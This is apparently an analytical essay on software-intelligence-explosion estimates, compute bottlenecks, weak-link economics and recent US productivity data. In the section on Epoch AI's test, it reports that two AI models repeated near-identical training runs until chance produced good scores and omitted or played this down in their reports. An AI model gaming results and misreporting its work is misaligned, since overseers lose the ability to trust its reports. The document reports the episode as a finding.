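Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that the simplest way to estimate returns to research is to divide the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. When growth is steady, this ratio equals λ/β because rising effort just offsets rising difficulty.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks*, by the research group Epoch AI, estimates that the computing power needed to train a model of a given ability falls about sixfold each year. That is 2.6 doublings of efficiency a year. If research effort tripled every year (an invented figure), it would double 1.6 times a year, and r would be 2.6 ÷ 1.6, or about 1.6. But nobody outside the AI companies knows how fast research effort has really grown.

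Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho estimated r for several kinds of software in 2024 and found that it could be above 1, but Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, describe the evidence as imperfect and mixed across fields. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, drew a stronger conclusion from the record of AI algorithms. They concluded that the feedback loop could overcome diminishing returns without more chips.

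Ho and Parker Whitfill published more detailed figures for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025). Their central estimates of r lie between 1.2 and 1.9. The 90% intervals are wide, at 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71, and 1.07 to 3.21. Only the last excludes values below 1, so in two of the three fields the data are compatible with AI research slowing down after full automation.

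Averaged over the three fields, the central estimates are 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for β. Chan and colleagues calculate that with these values, each doubling of software quality would take about 76% as long as the last. If the first doubling took 4.5 months, roughly the current pace, progress would be ten times faster after about 17 months, and a year's worth of progress at the old pace would take five weeks.

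A λ of 1.40 is hard to believe, however. It means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, and economists normally keep λ at 1 or below. Lowering λ to 1 can change the result a little or completely:

| | λ | β | r | Time until progress is ten times faster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central estimates | 1.40 | 1.01 | 1.39 | 17 months |
| λ lowered, same r | 1 | 0.72 | 1.39 | 23 months |
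| λ lowered, same β | 1 | 1.01 | 0.99 | Never |

The second row is more reasonable than the third, because historical data constrain the ratio more tightly than either number alone. But the third shows how little it would take to turn an explosion into a gradual slowdown.

The data are rough. Ho and Whitfill measured research effort by counting the people who published papers in a field. If they defined the field too narrowly, the count leaves out outsiders whose ideas the field used, and if they defined it too broadly, the count includes people who contributed nothing. Either mistake distorts r when the number of people counted grows at a different rate from the number who contributed.

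It is also unclear what A should measure. The derivation needs the efficiency of running a model, because that determines how many AI researchers a computer can run, but the estimates use the efficiency of training one. More efficient training produces better researchers rather than more of them, and nobody knows how many ordinary researchers a better one is worth. Most estimates also leave out improvements that developers make after the main stage of training, and counting those would probably raise r.

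Growth in computing power biases estimates of r the other way, because some algorithms help large models far more than small ones. Davidson gives an invented example in which a company trains a model with 10²⁵ operations in 2025, and another with 3 × 10²⁵ operations and new algorithms in 2026. Matching the second model with the old algorithms would have taken 10²⁶ operations, so the new ones seem 3.3 times as efficient. But a model trained with the new algorithms and only 10²⁵ operations might match what the old algorithms could do with 2.5 × 10²⁵, which would make the new ones only 2.5 times as efficient at that scale. The smaller figure is the relevant one for an explosion driven by software alone, because computing power would then hardly grow.

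Davidson thinks the bias is small, since companies probably compare their algorithms every few months, before computing power has grown much. But even in his example, r would fall by about a quarter, which would lower an estimate of 1.2 to 0.9 but leave an estimate of 1.9 well above 1.

### Whether researchers can replace computing power

Once AI can do the work of an expert, researchers will no longer be scarce. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI can generate about 10 trillion tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) a day. A model working on research problems uses about 500,000 tokens for a task that would take a person a working day. OpenAI's daily output would therefore be enough for the work of 20 million researchers, though this figure could be about ten times too high or too low. The leading companies now employ thousands of people.

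These researchers would have to share the same computers for their experiments. If an AI laboratory can run only 100 useful experiments a month, a thousandfold larger staff can choose them more carefully, but it can't run the hundred-and-first. How much this matters depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. Whitfill and Wu show that the condition for an explosion changes with it:

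| Elasticity | What it means | Condition for an explosion |
|---|---|---|
| Above 1 | More thinking can make up for fewer experiments | λ greater than β |
| Exactly 1 | It can do so in part | λ × labour's weight greater than β |
| Below 1 | A shortage of experiments eventually stops the gains | β below zero |

With an elasticity below 1, extra researchers eventually add almost nothing. Progress could speed up only if discoveries got easier as software improved, and then a fixed team of human researchers could also set off an intelligence explosion. Whitfill and Wu find this fairly implausible, and the record in other fields gives it little support.

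To estimate the elasticity, they used 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Wages rose over that period while computing became much cheaper. If firms respond by using far more computing per employee, computing and labor are good substitutes. The first version of the model gave an elasticity of 2.58, which means that when wages rise by 10% relative to the price of computing, a firm uses about 28% more computing per employee. On that estimate, limited computing power would not prevent an intelligence explosion.

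The second version assumes that useful experiments have to be nearly as large as the newest models. A single operation became cheaper, but models grew so quickly that the price of one large experiment rose faster than wages. The estimated elasticity was −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and an elasticity of zero would mean that researchers can't replace experiments at all. More efficient algorithms wouldn't help either, because they increase the effective computing power for experiments and for the final model in the same proportion.

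The data do not show which version is correct. The first rests on somewhat better data, but if it were correct, accounting for model size should not have changed the answer. Whitfill and Wu also had no yearly figures for research computing. They took a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on it as on training in 2024 and applied this ratio to every firm and year. In the second version, that amounts to assuming that the number of large experiments never changed, and they acknowledge that this could make the estimate badly wrong.

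The middle case may be the most realistic. In a model by the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, labour has a weight of 0.55 and research computing 0.45. An explosion then needs 0.55 × λ to exceed β, so r has to be above 1.8 instead of 1. Because researchers and computing power grew together in the past, the estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 may describe the effect of increasing both. If so, only the top of the range is high enough for AIs doing research to set off an explosion without more computing power.

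Running experiments with less computing power is the most promising way around the limit. Researchers can already predict some properties of large models from very small ones. If AI researchers kept getting better at this, the number of useful experiments could grow even with a fixed stock of chips. Whitfill and Wu note that a one-off improvement, such as being able to learn from experiments a thousandth of the size, would not change the condition for an explosion unless that fraction kept shrinking.

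### The time a generation takes

Equations like the one above assume that every improvement affects research immediately. In practice, developers have to train the new model first, and Chan and colleagues report that the longest training runs take three months or more. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, calls the time for one cycle of the feedback loop the generation time. He shows that AI capability can approach infinity at a finite date only if the generation time shrinks towards zero.

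Suppose that each generation of AI takes three months, and that the first doubles AI's abilities, the second multiplies them by four, the third by eight and the fourth by sixteen. After a year, they have grown 1,024-fold. Growth keeps speeding up, but AI's abilities never become infinite, because only four generations fit into a year, however large each step is.

Ord also questions the usual equation itself, in which any growth faster than exponential leads to a singularity in the mathematical sense. A slightly different one does not:

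dA/dt = A × log A

A starting value of 2 rises to about 6.6 after one unit of time, 168 after two and more than a million after three, but stays finite at every date. Nobody has evidence that AI will follow this equation. Ord argues that the choice of formula can build a singularity into a model without any data to support it.

This weakens predictions of a particular date more than it weakens predictions of very fast change. Companies can also shorten the loop by improving an existing model instead of training a new one from scratch, or by using more efficient algorithms to shorten training runs. Eth and Davidson think such workarounds could be enough, but Chan and colleagues, who include Davidson, say nobody knows how far the workarounds can go.

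Tasks that AI cannot do could also slow the loop. Davidson and three economists modelled this in July 2026, with AI speeding up both software and hardware research. They found that an explosion is still possible in principle, provided that automation advances fast enough. Chan and colleagues point out that there are still no data on which tasks will resist automation longest or how much they will hold back the rest.

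### Can AI invent a training method?

Until recently, this debate had to rely on historical evidence because AI did very little AI research. Companies and outside groups have now begun to measure AI's contribution to this research, starting with individual projects.

In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) describe Epoch AI's test of whether AI could carry out a research project from first idea to final result. Epoch gave two models 3,000 hours of AI chip time each and asked them to invent a training method. It compared their results with a recent human invention that neither had seen, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain after an adjustment for slower training, apparently by reusing older techniques. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 produced no useful method.

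Both also made their results look better than they were. They repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a good score, and their reports barely mentioned this or left it out. A person therefore had to check all the work, which reduces the time AI saves. Even with prior knowledge of the human method, newer models did not match it, so they had trouble carrying out ideas as well as coming up with them.

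The test was hard because Epoch AI chose an invention that had worked, and most human researchers given the same task and budget would probably have failed to equal it. The test also covered only one invention. But fully automated research would have to produce results like that invention repeatedly.

AI does much better when someone else sets the goal. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports that the company regularly asks its models to speed up a program that trains a small AI. In May 2025 the best model made the program about three times faster, and by April 2026 the best model made it about 52 times faster. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times faster. In another project, AI agents worked on getting a weak model to supervise a stronger one. They closed 97% of the gap between the worst and best possible results, while two human researchers closed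 23% in about a week. But people had chosen the problem and the scoring, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-sized models.

### From more code to faster progress

Anthropic also reported that AI wrote more than 80% of the code the company added in May 2026, and that a typical engineer was adding eight times as much code a day as in 2024. The company says the eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In a poll of 130 research staff in March, the median answer was that AI let them produce four times as much, which Anthropic also considers somewhat too high.

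The company went further in September. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed regular public figures on how much research AI does, how well people oversee it and how the company divides its computing power. It reported that the share of research and development work that AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1% in March to 26% in August, a figure Chan and colleagues cite. They also cite OpenAI's report from the same month, "Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI", as part of their evidence that the best systems now complete research tasks that take experts hours to days. They add that GPT-6 still fails some of OpenAI's debugging tasks that experienced researchers can solve.

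Figures like these measure how much work AI does, but they are not estimates of r. A company could automate a quarter of its work and progress no faster if that work had not been slowing it down.

### A doubling of speed at Anthropic

Anthropic's overall progress does seem to have sped up. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, examined the company from the inside for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Cotra (2026), who works at METR but took no part in the investigation, summarises the findings in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Between October 2025 and October 2026, Anthropic's models improved about twice as fast as in the year before, and AI was probably the main reason the faster pace continued. Outsiders can't check this properly, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most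 informative. METR also says much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

Cotra argues that AI must have sped up the researchers by far more than a factor of two. A model's ability depends on both software and the computing power used for training, and AI sped up only the software. Genewein and colleagues estimate that training computing power has grown about fourfold a year. If software efficiency grew sixfold a year, software would have to improve about 2.8 times as fast for the two combined to improve twice as fast, which is within Cotra's range of 2 to 3.

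Software progress needs experiments as well as labour. If the two matter equally and computing power follows its old path, labour has to increase by the square of the speed-up, so going 2 to 3 times faster takes 4 to 9 times as much labour. After several months at the faster pace, the remaining ideas are also harder than they would have been at the old one. Cotra therefore estimates an increase of roughly 10 times, close to the 12 times that Anthropic's staff informally report. The agreement is encouraging but not strong confirmation, because her figure depends on an assumed formula and theirs on impressions.

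If both are about right, a tenfold increase in effective labour made the company's models improve only twice as fast, which also shows how much computing power limits AI research.

Two critics accept the speed-up but doubt that AI caused most of it. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, starts from METR's estimate that AI was responsible for 80% of the speed-up. A company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to buy more computing power for their experiments, and Tadepalli calculates that accounting for this extra computing power cuts AI's share to less than half. For example, under Greenblatt's weights, if labour and research computing grow in the same proportion, labour deserves 55% of the credit, and 55% of 80% is 44%. The extra computing power may still be an indirect result of AI, but an explosion driven by software alone could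 not rely on it.

The blogger nostalgebraist suggested a different cause in a November 2026 comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform*. OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, which learn to work through a problem before answering. AI was not yet good enough at programming to have caused that speedup. Anthropic's models show a similar speedup in late 2025, so Anthropic may have got the same benefit from reasoning models a year later.

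The timing fits this explanation well, though METR may have seen unpublished evidence against it. Progress also seems to have been fairly steady before and after each change. One would expect a useful new tool or training method to cause a single jump to a higher speed, but if r were above 1 and AI did all the research, progress would keep getting faster.

People still do much of the work, so the absence of continuing acceleration doesn't show that r is below 1 either. Chan and colleagues cite a July 2026 analysis by Tom Cunningham and colleagues of the threshold at which AI progress would keep accelerating without more staff or computers. They conclude that the gains from AI have not yet reached this threshold but are probably approaching it.

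### Better algorithms or more computers

In December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's record of improvements in the first stage of training. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) wrote that better algorithms had contributed more than anything else to models' growing abilities in recent years. Most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that were the best available at the time. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) quotes Kaplan's colleague Sam McCandlish as saying that people tend to overestimate the number of operations. The article also reports that an unreleased model from November was clearly better than Fable 5.2, the company's best public model.

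According to Kaplan, most recent progress did not require a matching increase in the size of the final training run, which supports one part of the case for a software-driven intelligence explosion. But this doesn't settle whether the computing power needed for experiments limits research, because a company can train a model with a modest amount of computing power after using much more to find out how to train it. Kaplan still called computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research.

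To estimate r properly, outsiders would need to know how quickly a company's research staff and experiments have grown, and how well this year's algorithms perform with last year's computing power. Davidson has asked companies to publish the second of these. Ho and Whitfill recommend experiments designed to estimate r. A company could, for example, give several similar teams different amounts of computing power and compare their progress.

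## Bottlenecks between automated research and economic growth

Many economists accept that AI may soon outperform people at most intellectual work but still expect growth to stay well below 10% a year. They reason that almost every product depends on many tasks, and that people would still have to do some of them. A weak link is a necessary task that improves slowly and so limits the gain from faster progress elsewhere. Computing power for experiments may be a weak link in AI research. Even if research had no weak links, those in the rest of the economy could hold growth down.

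The idea is also known as O-ring theory. The economist Michael Kremer developed it in 1993, partly inspired by the rubber seals whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger (Conversable Economist, 2026).

### What an infinitely productive machine adds

Suppose that everything an economy makes needs two equally important tasks, design and assembly, and that output is their harmonic mean:

output = 2 / (1/design + 1/assembly)

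If both tasks run at a level of 1, output is 1. If AI makes design ten times as productive, output rises to 1.82, and at a hundred times it rises to 1.98. Even unlimited progress in design, which is half of the economy's work in this example, only doubles output to 2, and the first tenfold improvement brings most of that gain.

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, give a more general formula:

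output afterwards ÷ output before = (1 / (1 − s))^(σ / (1 − σ))

In this formula, s is the share of total costs that went to the tasks machines now do without limit, and σ (sigma) is the elasticity of substitution, or how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. In the example both are 0.5, which gives 2. The formula holds only when σ is below 1. At 1 or above, an unlimited supply of one task would allow unlimited output.

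The table applies the formula to different parts of the economy. The figures are multiples of current output.

| Work that becomes infinitely productive | Share of costs | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 2% | 1.01 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| All cognitive work | 33% | 1.19 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| Half of everything | 50% | 1.35 | 2 | 8 |
| Nearly everything | 95% | 3.6 | 20 | 8,000 |

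The gains in the upper rows are small partly because the formula assumes that nobody changes jobs. In the two-task economy, the designers could move to assembly. If they were as good at it as the existing workers, assembly would double and output would reach 4 instead of 2.

Even if weak links limit the total gain in output from automation, they imply slow growth only if automation is also slow. If output doubled over 30 years, growth would average 2.3% a year, but if it doubled over five years, growth would average 15%.

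### Jones and Tonetti's forecasts

Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti of Stanford estimated the pace of automation from American history. In their model, firms give each task to people or machines, whichever is cheaper, and machines improve faster than people. To measure how many tasks had switched to machines, they asked an AI research tool from OpenAI to list tasks that had existed since 1950 and judge how far firms had automated each one. By its estimates, machines did 33% of these tasks in 1950 and 81% in 2023, taking over about 1.7% of the remaining human tasks each year.

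From these estimates and official productivity data, Jones and Tonetti calculate that machines improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people did at the same kind of work. They also calculate that if firms had kept buying better machines after 1950 but had never given them new tasks, at least 87% of TFP growth up to 2023 would have disappeared. Growth came mostly from moving tasks to machines, because when machines do a fixed set of tasks, the tasks that people still do soon limit the gains from improving the machines.

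The elasticity of substitution, σ, is set at 0.3, based on studies of how easily capital replaces labour. Data on computers also support a low value. If computing power could easily replace other inputs, firms would spend a growing share of their budgets on it as it got cheaper. Instead, the share of American income paid for computers fell from 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%, although the number of transistors on a chip kept multiplying.

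The forecasts also include a feedback loop in which automation speeds up research and research speeds up automation. Jones and Tonetti assume that ideas get harder to find at about the rate Bloom and colleagues estimated for the whole economy. They run the model in two versions:

- If AI continues the historical pattern, growth rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075. Incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than they would have been with steady growth.
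- If every industry automates as quickly as the computer industry has, growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Incomes become infinite before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people.

Whether growth eventually explodes depends on a ratio that works much like the returns to research in AI:

(yearly improvement in people's own productivity + automation rate / (1 − σ)) / growth rate of output

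This ratio is (0.5 + 1.7/0.7) / 3, or about 0.98, with the historical figures, and about 2.1 with the computer industry's automation rate of 4%. Growth explodes if the ratio is above 1, so raising the automation rate from 1.7% to 1.8% would be enough to change the long-run forecast to explosive growth. Nobody can measure automation that precisely, and estimates from a chatbot are especially imprecise. The forecast for the next fifty years is less sensitive to the automation rate, because growth accelerates slowly whether the ratio is slightly above or slightly below 1.

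The historical estimates are less secure. If the true automation rate was half the chatbot's estimate, machines' minimum lead over people falls from 3.6 points a year to 0.1. Jones and Tonetti base their assumption that people improve by 0.5% a year on what they call "introspection".

*A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) makes the argument for a wider audience. Growth in American income per person stayed at about 2% a year through the arrival of electricity, antibiotics, computers and the internet. A desktop computer now has 100 million times as many transistors as one from the 1970s, but its owner's productivity has not risen in proportion. In a May 2026 talk with the same title, Jones suggested that the great inventions may have kept growth from slowing, and that AI might merely be the next one. He called this view pessimistic but possible. It fits Bloom and colleagues' finding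 that the same growth takes ever more research.

Jones expects AI to change the world much more between 2015 and 2045 than the internet did between 1990 and 2020. He also warns that weak links delay the benefits of AI but not its dangers, since damaging a single link can be enough to break the chain.

### From code to finished software

Programming is a good place to look for weak links, because AI has advanced quickly there and developers leave detailed records. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, combined records of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for sharing code, with data on their AI use. Tools that complete a programmer's lines raised coding activity by 40%. Adding agents that work alongside the programmer brought the increase to 140%, and adding agents that work alone, to 180%. But the number of projects rose by only 50%, and the number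 of releases by 30%.

Demirer and colleagues conclude that the human work between writing code and releasing it limited the gains. They estimate an elasticity of 0.25 between AI and human effort, even lower than the figure Jones and Tonetti assume for the economy. If a 180% rise in coding goes with a 30% rise in releases, a simple two-task formula with that elasticity implies that unlimited coding would raise releases by only about 33% if the rest of the work stayed the same.

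The gap could also be the kind of delay Brynjolfsson describes, since firms have had little time to reorganise testing and review around autonomous agents. App stores gained a moderate number of new apps, but people did not use apps more in total. This is more worrying for the optimists, because users' time is a weak link that faster testing would not remove.

### Housing, energy, transport and health

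In 2023 the economist Eli Dourado argued that the main obstacles in four large industries were rules and organisation, which better technology does not remove. In housing, he blamed mostly restrictions on land use. He had also once expected the internet to break the power of estate agents, but it had not. New energy projects need regulators' approval, and he traced the problems of American transport to regulation as well. In health, the cost of a clinical trial had risen from $10,000 to $500,000 per patient, mostly because of what he called dysfunction in the industry.

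Dourado expected AI to transform writing, pictures and film, but media make up perhaps 2% of the world economy. As a teenager, he watched a jerky video clip over a dial-up connection and decided online video would never work. Online video did work, but he notes that he would have been right to predict that it would never add much to economic growth.

Tyler Cowen similarly guesses, in *Why I think AI take-off is relatively slow* (2025), that AI will add half a percentage point a year to growth. He says he is as optimistic about the technology as the people who work on it. But he argues that if AI produces ten times as many good ideas for drugs, the supply of new drugs will be limited by how quickly the Food and Drug Administration can approve them. Government and subsidised industries make up much of the economy and will adopt AI slowly. They also take a growing share of spending as other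 goods get cheaper, an effect economists call cost disease. Thiel relied on the same effect in his calculation about shrinking manufacturing.

Like Jones, Cowen points to how steady American growth has been, and he adds that financial markets are not pricing in a rapid transformation. He calls his estimate of an extra half a percentage point of annual growth "very much a guess", but says it would make the world very different after a few decades. That overstates the effect, since growth of 2.5% instead of 2% would make people about 22% richer after forty years than they would otherwise be.

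Dourado and Cowen both continue the stagnation thesis but give it a different cause. Cowen once blamed a shortage of easy discoveries, but he now expects many discoveries and thinks society will be slow to use them. This is closer to Thiel's view, and Dourado says the Great Stagnation will continue unless politics removes the obstacles. The new version is harder to test, because an AI breakthrough would have been evidence against a shortage of ideas, but even a large one is not evidence against a shortage of people and institutions able to use it.

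### How slow is slow?

Economists who expect weak links to restrain AI disagree widely about how much. Daron Acemoglu forecast in 2024 that AI would add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to TFP growth over a decade, while Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel forecast 0.7 points. The MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* shows that both forecasts use the same formula and differ only in their inputs.

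At the upper end of forecasts, Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, consider growth of 4% to 5% a year a reasonable baseline for rich countries over the next 10 to 15 years. They describe themselves as extremely bullish on AI and think that an explosion in its abilities is already happening. But they call growth above 10% in that period "extremely unlikely", because they expect AI to affect GDP only after long and variable delays.

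Growth of 4% to 5% would end the great stagnation. Even in the 50 years to 1970, American output grew more slowly than that. Moll and Imas reject explosive growth, but their forecast implies much faster growth than Cowen's half a percentage point.

### If machines can do every task

AI company insiders expect much more. Moll and Imas quote Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, as saying AI could raise growth to 10–15% a year. The essayist Leopold Aschenbrenner says 30% or more, and the Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas advises people to plan for the economy to double in a year during the 2030s.

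The argument for such figures accepts that weak links limit growth. In the two-task economy, growth stops when people cannot do assembly any faster. If robots can also do assembly, the economy can build more robots, which assemble still more robots. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), by Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, makes this argument. They think growth could become about ten times faster if AI can replace people in all kinds of work. They add that even partial automation could bring a very large one-off rise in output, despite severe bottlenecks. In Jones and Tonetti's model, growth also becomes explosive once machines can do every task.

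A model from Epoch AI reaches fast growth sooner. *AI and explosive growth redux* reports growth above 20% a year when AI has taken over only 30% of economically useful tasks, and above 30% a year once that share reaches somewhere between 50% and 70%. Growth this fast is compatible with weak links if automation happens within a few years. But *GATE* (2025), the paper that describes the model, acknowledges that the model omits regulations that could keep people in jobs such as judge or lawyer, so it doesn't answer Dourado or Cowen.

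Besiroglu also argues in Asterisk's *The Great Inflection?* that growth has sped up greatly before, and that poor countries catching up with rich ones have often grown by more than 10% a year. Catch-up growth is good evidence that a society can build factories and retrain workers at that pace, but those countries started from a low level and were copying technology that already worked elsewhere. Cowen used a different precedent in Marginal Revolution's *The forthcoming rate of economic growth?* (2022). Responding to a prediction of growth above 20% within ten years, he pointed out that electricity and mass consumption had remade the world in the fifty years after 1870 without, as far as he knew, any extreme growth figures.

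In August 2026 Moll and Andrew Ho bet on Moll's view, staking $240,000 against $60,000 from the philosopher William MacAskill and two others, according to Marginal Revolution's *A Big Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026). MacAskill's side wins if American output per person rises by at least 15% in a single year, measured from its previous peak, by the end of 2033. At those odds, MacAskill's side of the bet is worth taking for anyone who puts the chance of such growth above 20%, so he and his partners need not think it likely.

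### Coey's objections to the model

Dominic Coey's *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) criticises an early version of Jones and Tonetti's paper. He considers it a reasonable account of past automation but thinks its forecasts leave out most of what is special about AI. In the model, new ideas improve machines at all tasks in a fixed pattern, whereas Coey expects firms to aim their research at the bottlenecks, because whoever removes one could make a fortune. This is his best point, though care and teaching have been expensive for decades and the potential reward has not yet been enough to get them automated.

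The model also has a single stock of ideas, so it cannot represent AI that improves AI faster than it improves anything else. Jones and Tonetti assume that research will stay as hard as it has been, whereas Coey thinks AI may help scientists combine earlier work and choose better experiments. He would also add digital workers, whose numbers grow with investment rather than with population. Adding them changes the forecast only if they can do the tasks that limit output; more programmers, for example, would not speed up construction work.

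Finally, the model assumes that people and machines compete for each task and never share it. If a nurse with an AI assistant can look after twice as many patients, the weak link improves even though a person still does the work. Coey admits that suggesting such changes is much easier than building a model that includes them.

### How long the last human tasks last

Jones and Tonetti think people will probably keep doing some kinds of work for decades, such as rewiring an old building, running a kindergarten class or calming a patient with dementia at night. *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a post on the blog Bayesian Investor, predicts that robots will match people at general physical work by about 2030, and will do better than people at any of those tasks that growth requires. It forecasts growth of at least 30% by 2040. The latest run of the faster version of Jones's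 model gives 13% for that year.

In Jones and Tonetti's equations, automation raises growth in income per person by the yearly rate of automation divided by (1 − σ), as long as capital's share of income stays about the same. The table shows the result for several rates.

| Remaining human tasks automated each year | Years for them to halve | Growth added, σ = 0.3 | Growth added, σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
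| 1.7% (American average since 1950) | 41 | 2.4% | 3.4% |
| 4% (computer industry) | 17 | 5.7% | 8% |
| 7% | 10 | 10% | 14% |
| 21% | 3 | 30% | 42% |

The elasticity (σ) has a moderate effect on growth, but the pace of automation has a much larger one. Even with σ at 0.3, double-digit growth is possible if machines take over half of the remaining human work every ten years. The two sides therefore disagree about whether AI will keep replacing people task by task, leaving a long tail of tasks that are hard to automate, or is general enough to automate all of those tasks quickly.

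*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and three colleagues, 2026), published for the Anthropic Institute in September 2026, treats the pace of AI as an input. In its scenarios, AI adds less than half a percentage point to growth by 2030 if change is modest. If AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by then, growth reaches 15% a year and nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed.

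The American automation rate has been stable since 1950 and has fallen slightly since 2000, which supports those who expect slow change. But none of the machines used in that period could learn new tasks as generally as AI can, and Jones and Tonetti's data end in 2023 or earlier. Robots also have to be built, and someone has to permit their use. Even a robot that could run a kindergarten would not automate the job if parents wanted a person to do it. If 90% of spending went to services that people insisted on getting from other people, and output of everything else doubled every year, the economy would initially grow by about 10% a year. That rate would fall as the other goods became cheaper and took up a smaller share of spending.

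## Productivity and the stagnation thesis since 2022

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and generative AI, which produces text, images and computer code, came into general use soon afterwards. In the almost four years of American data since then, productivity has grown faster than in the 2010s, but economists disagree about how much faster and whether AI has contributed much.

### The official record

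Output per hour in the American nonfarm business sector was 2.1% higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year before, according to the November edition of the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). The table compares that figure with earlier ones, in percent a year. The first row uses Syverson's figure for output per hour and Gordon's for total factor productivity (TFP) in 1996–2004, and the other rows use the bureau's figures.

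| | Output per hour | TFP |
|---|---|---|
| 1995–2004 | nearly 3.0 | 1.4 |
| 2007–2019 | 1.5 | 0.6 |
| End of 2019 to third quarter of 2026 | 2.2 | 1.0 (to 2025) |
| 2023 | 2.0 | – |
| 2024 | 3.2 | 1.5 |
| 2025 | 2.3 | 0.8 |
| Year to third quarter of 2026 | 2.1 | – |

Productivity growth has regained about half of what it lost after the internet boom. At the recent rate of 2.2% a year, output per hour doubles in 32 years, compared with 47 years at the earlier rate of 1.5%. But 2.2% is also the average since 1947, including the slow decades. Growth was fastest in 2024 and has been lower since, while AI has become far more capable and more widely used.

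TFP accounts for about 0.4 points of the 0.7-point improvement on 2007–2019, and a faster rise in capital per hour accounts for most of the rest. The TFP figures date from March 2026. A revision of the national accounts that September raised estimated growth in output per hour by 0.2 points in both 2024 and 2025, so the bureau may yet raise its TFP figures too.

Revisions of that size are common, and they matter in an argument about a few tenths of a point. The Bureau of Labor Statistics first estimated annualised productivity growth in the fourth quarter of 2025 at 2.8%, as the exchange operator CME Group reported at the time, but by August 2026 the estimate was 1.6%. Growth in the second quarter of 2026 was revised up from 1.4% to 2.1%. The most important change came in March, when the bureau cut its estimates of hours worked for six quarters in a row without changing its estimates of output.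 Because the same output now took fewer hours, average productivity growth since 2019 rose from 2.0% to 2.2% in one release. The bureau will revise its latest figures on 8 December 2026.

### How fast was 2025?

Erik Brynjolfsson wrote in the Financial Times in February 2026 that AI's effect on productivity was now visible. He put productivity growth in 2025 at about 2.7%, nearly twice the average of the previous decade. Statisticians had just sharply lowered their estimate of how many people firms had hired, yet output had kept growing. Brynjolfsson took this as a sign that firms were starting to benefit from earlier reorganisation, the upward part of the J-curve. The Economist estimated growth at about 1.9% and was less convinced.

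The official figure, which compares all of 2025 with all of 2024, is now 2.3%, exactly halfway between Brynjolfsson's estimate and The Economist's. Brynjolfsson had to estimate the last quarter before the government published it, and the output growth forecast he used proved much too high. His number is closer to growth from the fourth quarter of 2024 to the fourth quarter of 2025, which the Bureau of Labor Statistics put at 2.5% in its August release. The Economist's number is similar to the early official data. In January the Bureau put growth over the year to the third quarter of 2025 at 1.9%, and by August it had raised that to 2.5%.

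Productivity grew well in 2025, but less than in 2024, so 2025 is a poor candidate for the start of a boom. Brynjolfsson's inference from weak hiring is also incomplete. Hours worked rose by only 0.4% in 2025, but that could be because firms needed fewer people or because fewer people were available, as baby boomers retire and immigration falls.

### Did AI cause the pickup?

Syverson reviewed the evidence in an August 2026 essay for the Economic Innovation Group, a think tank. He dates the faster growth from mid-2022, after a large distortion from the pandemic had ended. Productivity had appeared to jump when the pandemic closed restaurants and shops, because the people who lost their jobs produced less per hour than the average worker, and it fell back when they returned. From mid-2022 it grew by about 2.2% a year.

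US productivity growth began to accelerate a few months before ChatGPT appeared, when AI investment was still small relative to the economy. Syverson therefore doubts that AI alone started the acceleration. He notes that Americans had begun to change jobs and start companies more often during the pandemic, at about the right time to explain the faster growth. Workers who move to better-run firms raise output per hour without any new technology.

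The bureau's averages strengthen this argument. According to its August figures, productivity grew 2.1% a year from the end of 2019 to mid-2026. If it grew 2.2% a year after mid-2022, it must have grown about 1.9% a year in the two and a half years before that, well above the rate of the 2010s. Most of the improvement therefore predates generative AI.

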